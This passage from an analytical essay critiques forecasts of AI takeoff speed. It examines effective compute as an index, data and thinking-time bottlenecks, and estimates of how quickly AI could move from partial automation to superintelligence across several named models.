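The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Without any new inventions, a series of ever larger transformers improves by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with earlier transformers. This matters for Davidson's scale because its base year is 2020, three years after the transformer appeared. The later changes that Gundlach and colleagues count made training at most about ten times as efficient by 2023, whereas doubling every eight months from 2020 would have made it 23 times as efficient.

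*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* proposes treating software as an exponent on computing instead of a multiplier. Whether this makes takeoff faster or slower depends on the supply of computing. From published results on speech models, the reviewer calculates that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs would grow another 150-fold between a training run of 10^24 FLOP and one of 10^36. If one more design had the same effect, developers could cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs) with 3.4 OOMs of extra computing, and with three such designs they would need 2.4.

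If the supply of chips is fixed, the same effect slows progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the single multiplier misspecified and describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Automated researchers might then improve algorithms suddenly but gain little until more chips arrived. They might also miss the best ideas, because a method that works well at scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment. That weakens Davidson's suggestion that AGIs could overcome a compute shortage by running huge numbers of small experiments.

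But scale can't explain most of the recent gains. The 63 percent figure assumes that training runs grow about fourfold a year. If they grow by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2 a year, as estimated for Anthropic, the same relationship gives gains of only 35 to 50 percent a year, far below the sixfold improvement that Ho, Denain and colleagues found. The objection is therefore serious for models of a software explosion on fixed chips, but less so for the FTM and GATE, where computing keeps growing.

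Using one multiplier for both training and running AI causes a separate problem. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at three estimates that seem to agree that the computing or cost needed halves every six to eight months. Two concern training. The third concerns running AI, and the post attributes that progress mostly to distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. *GATE* acknowledges that distillation makes existing abilities cheaper without adding many new ones. Fast progress in distillation would therefore increase the number of digital workers but not the range of tasks they could do.

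### Data, training environments and experience on the job

Better data may explain much of the progress that better algorithms don't. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from updating a model's design and its training text. They moved from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a much newer open model, and from a 2019 collection of web pages popular on Reddit to a far larger, carefully filtered collection from 2025. Most of the improvement came from the data, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on model design mattered much less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that most software progress may be due to better data.

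This need not undermine the index if developers can improve data by spending more on computing and programmers. GATE counts such improvements as software. The problem is data that takes time or permission to collect. Filtering web pages is quick, but recording how nurses run a ward, or how a negotiator recovers from a mistake, requires access to workplaces and months of observation.

Data quality is the first of Kannegieter's five arguments for longer timelines. He expected AI-generated text to pollute the web, copyright suits to restrict training, and professional bodies such as the American Medical Association to withhold data in health care, which is 18 percent of the American economy. He also cited a forecast that high-quality text could run out by 2026. None of this has stopped general progress so far, partly because AI can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. He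 also argued that much expertise was never written down, which still applies to jobs where a computer can't check the work.

Davidson and Epoch AI both concede that their models leave out data as a separate input. To see how including it would change the interval, suppose that going from 20 to 100 percent automation takes four OOMs more effective compute and also 1,000 times more records of people at work. Effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, as it has recently, and the records triple every year. If AI needs both, then

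years = the longer of (4 ÷ 1.2) and (3 ÷ 0.48)

which is 6.3 years, because the data takes longer. Extra computing may be able to replace some of the data, for example by generating practice problems. The table assumes an exchange rate of two OOMs of computing for one OOM of data, and adds a case in which automated research makes effective compute grow ten times as fast. All the figures for data are invented.

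| What AI needs | Compute grows 1.2 OOMs a year | Compute grows 12 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 3.3 years | 4 months |
| Compute and data, with no replacement | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Compute and data, with some replacement | 4.6 years | 9 months |

Faster AI research shortens the time from partial to full automation only if computing can replace data. If it can, a takeoff of less than a year is still possible, even if it takes a lot of computing to replace a little data.

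Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the argument that AI will need millions of examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such bottlenecks would slow an explosion but not prevent it from accelerating. That seems plausible for AI research, where a computer can run the experiment and score the result. It is less convincing for the whole economy, so missing data probably makes three years too short to automate all cognitive tasks.

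### Thinking time as a substitute for training

AI can often do better on a hard problem if it thinks for longer, which makes the size of the training run a less reliable guide to ability. *GATE* represents this as

capability = training compute × (extra compute for thinking)^(1/m)

With the default m of 2, thinking time is worth at most 2.5 OOMs of training. Epoch AI considers values of m between 1 and 2 realistic. But the model's website lets users set m from 1 to 4 and allow up to ten million times more thinking, which can make thinking time worth anywhere from 0.75 to 7 OOMs of training.

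Davidson allowed for a reduction of one to three orders of magnitude (OOMs) in the training run. The reviewer noticed that the draft model had this feature switched off and objected, because the results were very sensitive to it. Davidson had written that the evidence supported an exchange of "at least a few OOMs". The reviewer's own analysis allowed no more than about three.

The reasoning models released since late 2024 offer some support for these figures. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that moving from ordinary to reasoning models brought about the same improvement as a tenfold increase in training compute. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and its GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from further training of that model. This shows that a developer can improve a model a lot without a larger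 initial training run.

These models received extra reinforcement learning as well as more time to think, so this isn't a clean test of the exchange rate. A gain of one order of magnitude is also well below the 2.5 that GATE allows. Researchers could measure the exchange rate directly by giving the same model different limits on thinking time and comparing the results with those of models trained with more compute.

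Thinking time also affects cost. At the prices Davidson used in the *Takeoff speeds report*, enough computing to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. If AI had to think 100 times as much to make up for a training run one OOM too small, it would cost $1,000 an hour. A company might pay that to design a better chip but not to answer customers' emails. AI might therefore be able to do a task long before automating it was profitable, and the effective compute of the training run alone wouldn't determine when AI could do the task or when automating it would become profitable.

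If longer thinking helps with all tasks equally, it brings both 20%-AI and 100%-AI forward and has little effect on the gap between them. But it probably helps most where AI can check its own answers, as in mathematics and programming. In that case, it could let AI solve some very hard problems before it can do ordinary jobs.

### More than one kind of difficulty

The models rank tasks by the compute they require, but AI is already far better than people at some difficult tasks and worse at some easy ones. The reviewer suggests ranking tasks both by how much intelligence a person needs for them and by how hard they are for machines relative to people. Automation would then start with tasks that are easy on both counts, and take longer than if it depended on only one of the rankings.

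Algorithms can also improve at different speeds for different tasks. Suppose that in 2020, automating nursing took four OOMs more physical compute than automating programming. Since then, new methods have made AI 1,000 times as efficient at learning to program but only ten times as efficient at learning to nurse, so the gap is now six OOMs. Forecasters who used an average efficiency figure would miss this and underestimate the time between automating the first job and the second.

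Effective compute can still work as an index if AI progress is somewhat uneven across tasks. GATE needs only a curve for the total share of tasks automated, and according to Epoch AI's paper, the framework would work with a curve of any shape. Tasks can also swap places in the order of automation without changing the total. Ho, Denain and colleagues put many benchmarks on a single scale, which suggests that AI's abilities tend to improve together. But benchmarks mostly cover work that is easy to score, so this is weak evidence about jobs such as nursing.

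Kannegieter's second argument is that some tasks require common sense, which no amount of computing power would give to 2020-era models. He pointed out that the best program scored 31 percent on a test of abstract visual puzzles where people averaged 84. Those figures are from 2023, though, and AI now does a quarter of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision, which it probably couldn't do if it were unable to generalise. Davidson replied that abstraction might come with scale, but agreed that new ideas, for example about memory, might be needed, which could cause a significant delay.

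Both were right in a way. AI did need new methods, as much of its progress since then has come from reinforcement learning and long reasoning. But those methods arrived within about a year, without the long pause that Kannegieter thought possible. Nobody can tell whether larger models built with 2020 methods would have got as far.

He makes a stronger point about reliability. An AI trader that brings in $140,000 a year is worse than a person who brings in $150,000, but a bank that pays the person $100,000 would still prefer the AI. Under Davidson's definition, AI can readily automate that task even though it is worse at it. But in a hospital or a power station, an occasional serious error could rule AI out. Mediocre systems might therefore automate the first 20 percent of tasks early, while the last ones wait for near-perfect reliability, which would lengthen the interval between partial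 and full automation.

Physical work is a further difficulty, because even the FTM's cognitive tasks include deciding where a plumber's wrench should go, which AI may need robots to learn. The reviewer notes that Davidson represents a shortage of robots only indirectly, by giving machinery a larger role in production. GATE includes physical tasks but has no robots. Epoch AI's paper says that separating manual from cognitive work would probably matter a great deal, but that nobody has good enough data to do it. A three-year interval is therefore more believable for office work than for all cognitive tasks, and least believable for all paid work.

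### A training requirement borrowed from brains

The FTM and GATE rely on Cotra's comparison with the brain, and small changes to that comparison have large effects. The reviewer wouldn't be surprised if an artificial network needed only 1 percent as many connections as the human cortex, because computers are faster and less noisy and have a better learning rule. A network 100 times smaller takes about 100 times less compute to run, and if it also needs 100 times less data, training takes 10,000 times less compute. That would lower Davidson's requirement from 10^36 to 10^32 FLOP, a change as large as the gap between 20 and 100 percent automation.

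Brain comparisons also give conflicting results. Cotra estimates that a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. Developers passed that amount years ago without producing 100%-AI, so that much computation isn't enough with existing methods.

*GATE* defends the approach by citing a prediction by Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1976 that computer vision had 1.6 million times less processing power than the human visual system. At the pace of Moore's law, computers would close that gap by about 2016, and computer vision did become impressive around then. However, one successful prediction, picked out afterwards, is weak evidence for a number that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

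Forecasters can reject the brain comparison and still use effective compute. The AI Futures Project instead estimates the required amount from AI's measured performance, so it can at least correct the estimate as new evidence arrives.

Kannegieter's other three arguments concern how quickly effective compute will grow:

- **Economic growth:** automation may raise output less than the FTM assumes, leaving less money to reinvest. Davidson agreed that his growth figures were too high, but thought that the share of output invested in AI mattered more.
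- **Duplicated research:** competing companies and countries repeat one another's work. With a much larger penalty for this, the online version of the FTM moves full automation from 2040 to 2045, though a commenter who used other settings found a delay of only two or three years.
- **War over Taiwan:** an invasion could destroy TSMC's factories and set chip technology back by about 20 months.

These arguments could all be correct while effective compute remained a good predictor of what AI can do.

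### When a crude index works, and how to test it

A single index can forecast AI progress well without describing how AI learns. Spending on AI has paid for chips, data and researchers at the same time, so any one of them would have tracked progress fairly well. *GATE* points out that simple formulas predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of training data, and argues that few other factors predict progress as well as compute adjusted for software. This is a good defence as long as the inputs keep growing together.

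In a takeoff, automated researchers could improve algorithms much faster than factories could supply chips or workplaces could supply data. Effective compute is therefore a less reliable index once AI does most of the research, and least reliable during the final acceleration, when the models produce their shortest doubling times.

The multiplier would be fairly cheap to test. A developer could train a 2020-style model and a current one at several sizes, on the same data, and compare them on many kinds of work. If the newer design had about the same advantage on all of them, a single multiplier would be enough to describe it. Repeating the comparison with old and new data would show how much of the progress came from data.

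Better estimates of efficiency would also help determine whether software progress can be self-reinforcing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that it is in 49 percent of simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether it is, compared with 24 percent for all other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

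The data question is harder to answer from outside the companies. *We run out of data in 2028-2031* asks how much it would cost to give every major job the kind of training that mathematics and coding now get, and how quickly AI could lower that cost. It also asks whether models are getting better at applying what they learn in one field to others. If they are, developers could skip much of the job-by-job training, and compute would again be a reasonable guide to how fast automation spreads.

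## What the models can say about capability beyond human tasks

Most of these models measure AI ability as the share of human tasks that AI can do, so they couldn't be used to predict when superintelligence might arrive, even with a perfect measure of effective compute. On Davidson's best guesses, AI trained with 10^36 effective FLOP can do 100 percent of cognitive tasks, and so can AI trained with 10^42. The two systems would get the same score even if the second could design chips that no human engineer could.

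A scale that never reaches 100 percent also can't measure capability beyond human tasks. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), AI takes over more and more of AI research without ever doing all of it. In most simulations, AI is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035 as it is today, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. Yet a rise from 99 to 99.9 percent automation only means that AI can do more of what people already do. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, says it can't forecast the step to superintelligence because it leaves out superhuman research taste.

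### What keeps growing after full automation

GATE still gives the number of digital workers and the level of world output after full automation, though its training compute falls to zero. In the growth models of Korinek and Suh and of Jones and Tonetti, the only remaining measures are output and income. Forethought's models track software efficiency, and the AI Futures Model tracks research taste.

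Of these models, the FTM calculates the most quantities, including the number of AGIs, the efficiency of chips and algorithms, and world output. It also calculates "cognitive output", which the *Takeoff speeds report* measures by how many remote human workers would add the same value. If a company using AI makes as much progress in a month as 1,000 people could make without it, its cognitive output is 1,000 workers. Many ordinary minds and a few brilliant ones could have the same cognitive output, so the measure can't distinguish between them. It also can't be applied to work that no number of people could do.

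Ord argues that models based on efficiency describe a "labour explosion" and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### More workers, faster workers or better ones

Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 AI workers, each as good and as fast as a human researcher, and algorithms then become 1,000 times as efficient at training and running AI. The company could run a million copies of the same AI, or 1,000 copies at 1,000 times the speed if the chips allow it.

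It could also train a larger system. Larger networks need more data as well, so a thousandfold increase in training compute pays for a network only about 32 times as large. Each copy then takes 32 times as much computing to run:

copies = 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 32,000

| Use of the thousandfold gain | Workers | Speed of each | Quality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies | 1,000,000 | Human | Human |
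| Faster copies | 1,000 | 1,000 times human | Human |
| A larger system | 32,000 | Human | Better, by an unknown amount |

The first two options supply the same amount of labour but suit different work. If a proof takes ten years of thought and each step depends on the last, a million slow workers can't finish it any sooner, but one fast worker can finish it in less than four days. The slow workers do just as well at checking a million separate contracts. The larger system might find a proof that neither of the others would find in any amount of time.

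The FTM and GATE both count AI labour in units of human workers, so neither can represent that last advantage. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, similarly convert effective compute into a number of copies. They note that an explosion in algorithms would also be an explosion in intelligence only on the added assumption that intelligence keeps rising without limit as effective training compute grows. This need not hold for every task, since more computing improves a program's play at noughts and crosses, for example, only until it plays perfectly.

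*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines the quality and quantity of AI labour in one growth rate. It multiplies tenfold yearly growth in effective training compute by 2.5-fold growth in the compute for running AI, and concludes that AI's cognitive labour grows about 25-fold a year. The number of human researchers, adjusted for their effectiveness, grows by at most 4 percent a year. The comparison is useful for total research effort, but it assumes the point in question, that a tenfold larger training run is worth ten times the labour.

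### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI objects to models that add all research labour into a single total, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many complementary tasks. A fixed number of people can do any of them, and a fixed stock of chips runs AI that can do some. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each unit of computing does on those tasks. Progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips only if both of these returns are above 1:

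efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

capability returns = rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth rate of research input]

Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.61, as in GATE. A lower σ would reduce the capability returns, because the remaining human tasks would hold research back more.

The main evidence on efficiency is how quickly it has become cheaper to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combined with three estimates based on training, this gives efficiency growth of about 2.5 times a year. Staff at leading AI companies has grown almost as fast, about 2.4 times a year. Dividing the continuously compounded growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of staff (0.86) gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

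Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The lengths of 96 timed tasks suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work people still do. If people did half of the research today, they would do 20 percent after one doubling, 8 percent after two and 3 percent after three. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

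The returns are very uncertain, ranging in the simulations from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability (95 percent intervals). Both exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations, only capability does in 37 percent, only efficiency does in 7 percent, and neither does in the remaining 7 percent. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability of an explosion.

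The lower return also determines how quickly progress accelerates in the long run. Each time cumulative research doubles, after allowing for duplicated work, the pace of progress changes by a factor of

2^(lower return − 1)

With a return of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research speeds progress up by only 5 percent, so cumulative research would have to grow by about 14 orders of magnitude to make progress ten times as fast. With a return of 2.21, the top of the 95 percent interval for the lower return, a sevenfold increase would be enough. Both cases count as explosions, but only the second resembles the takeoffs Davidson describes. Progress could accelerate more quickly at first, while human work is the main bottleneck and gains in capability relieve it.

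The paper's inputs imply a calendar time for automation, though the paper doesn't state one. If each doubling of the time horizon removes 60 percent of the remaining human work, going from 20 to 99 percent automation of AI research takes about five doublings, or 21 months. With software progress alone, it takes almost four years. These figures assume that real research resembles METR's tasks, which are probably tidier.

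Despite its title, the paper doesn't describe AI becoming more capable than people. Within each task, Tadepalli treats an AI that does outstanding work as equivalent to one that does adequate work cheaply. If AI became better than any person at choosing experiments, this would appear in the model as a gain in efficiency. The model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments and never reaches full automation. Tadepalli says studying fully automated research would require a different model.

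### Converting effective compute into human ability

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt (2025) tries to estimate the missing quality directly. He expects about six orders of magnitude (OOMs) of software progress in the year after AI fully automates AI research, if a company goes as fast as it can. For each OOM, he guesses that developers could get three times as many AI copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better within its profession.

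| | At full automation of AI research | Six OOMs later |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed | 50 times human | 200 times human |
| Equivalent number of parallel workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Quality | About as good as the tenth-best AI researcher | About 6 SDs above the best person |

The best person in a profession of two million is about five SDs above the median. Someone six SDs above the median would be the best in that profession across 500 Earths combined, and someone seven SDs above would be the best across 400,000. Greenblatt's AI would be about 11 SDs above the median.

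His figure of 1.2 SDs is a judgement based on conflicting evidence:

| Evidence | SDs gained per OOM |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that people take | About 1 |
| Successive OpenAI reasoning models in programming and mathematics contests | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, during training | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 6 |

He gives the most weight to the exams and contests because he expects automated research to continue the recent trend in machine learning. But exam results can be a poor guide to professional work, and some of his standard deviations are for the general population rather than for a single profession.

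Greenblatt also considers measuring ability by rank. By this measure, each OOM improves AI's rank 20-fold, for example from the 1,000th-best engineer to the 50th-best. After six OOMs, AI would be roughly the best out of a million Earths, whereas 11 SDs, taken literally, means the best out of about 3 × 10^21 Earths. The two scales fit the human range about equally well, but beyond that range they differ by 15 orders of magnitude. He prefers SDs because the best Go programs seem further ahead of people than the rank measure would predict, though he thinks rank may work better near the top of the human range.

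A second method doesn't use effective compute. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few, a gap of about three SDs. If full automation then brings five years of progress in one year, AI improves by two and a half times that gap, or 7.5 SDs. This agrees with the first method, but the agreement is only somewhat reassuring because Greenblatt chose the inputs to both. If AI had already tripled the pace of progress during a one-year climb from median to best, the same five years of progress would add only about five SDs.

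Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than his usual work and describes the error bars as huge. Even if the standard deviation estimates are right, being six standard deviations better may not help much in a field where extra ability soon stops improving results. He still thinks these systems would vastly outcompete the rest of the world at cognitive work, partly because there would be so many of them.

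His conversion makes it possible to estimate a distance that Davidson never derived when he argued for superintelligence within a year. On the AI Futures Project's definition, superintelligence must lead the best people by twice their lead over the median professional. In a field of two million, that is ten SDs. Greenblatt's AI starts about one SD below the best in most fields, so it has to gain 11:

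| SDs gained per OOM | OOMs to superintelligence | Time at 6 OOMs a year (Greenblatt) | Time at 3 OOMs a year (tenfold faster than yearly doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 22 months | 3.7 years |
| 1.2 | 9.2 | 18 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 5.5 | 11 months | 22 months |
| 4 | 2.8 | 6 months | 11 months |

A looser definition would shorten all of these times. GATE's limit of four OOMs on software progress would rule out the first three rows unless more or better chips made up the difference. Davidson's figure of less than a year is possible, but only with very fast software progress or a more generous conversion than Greenblatt's.

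### Fast economic growth without better minds

Explosive growth in GATE might look like a sign of superintelligence, but nothing in the model makes AI better than people. According to Epoch AI, growth accelerates mainly because the labour force becomes so much larger. If combined labour and capital both grow a thousandfold and technology stays fixed, then

output = 1,000^0.65 × 1,000^0.35 = 1,000 times as much

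At 30 percent growth a year, the economy would grow a thousandfold in about 26 years, and it would then resemble a thousand copies of the original.

Superhuman AI could also exist in a slowly growing economy. A system far better than any human mathematician would add little to world output by proving theorems, and regulations or equipment shortages could stop a superhuman AI engineer from building its designs. Growth figures can show that there is a great deal of machine labour, but measuring its ability requires testing it on tasks that the best people can't do.

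### The two intervals compared

The AI Futures Project notes that neither the FTM's nor GATE's developers claim to model progress after full automation well. The project's own model does compute a path to superintelligence.

Lifland and colleagues also cite a newer toy model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives about a year after November 2026 if software progress can sustain its own acceleration. That year includes both the remaining automation and the step from full automation to superintelligence.

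GATE's first interval in the table is an inference that assumes AI can do about 30 percent of tasks in 2027 and full automation arrives between 2034 and 2040. The AI Futures Project reports the 2034 date for GATE's median inputs. The models automate different kinds of work, so intervals from different rows can't be added together.

| Model | From partial to full automation | From full automation to superintelligence | Treatment of the second interval |
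|---|---|---|---|
| FTM | About 3 years, from 20 to 100% of cognitive tasks | Less than a year | Argued separately |
| GATE | Roughly 7 to 13 years, from 30 to 100% of economic tasks | None | Not addressed |
| Korinek and Suh | 5 or 20 years, by assumption | None | Not addressed |
| Jones and Tonetti | None given, and people may always keep some tasks | None | Not addressed |
| METR's simpler model | About 6.5 years, from 25–50% to 99% of AI research | None | Not addressed |
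| Tadepalli's model | None given, but its inputs imply 21 months from 20 to 99% of AI research | None | Not addressed |
| Davidson and Houlden | None, as the model starts with AI research fully automated | None, but a 60% chance of at least three years' progress in the first year | Computes progress, not the arrival of superintelligence |
| AI Futures Model | About 1.5 years, from an Automated Coder to TED-AI | Not reported separately, but a median of 5 years from an Automated Coder with Lifland's 2025 inputs | Computed, with a rough conversion to general ability |
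| Davidson's newer toy model | Included in the next column | About a year from November 2026 | Computed, if software progress can sustain its own acceleration |
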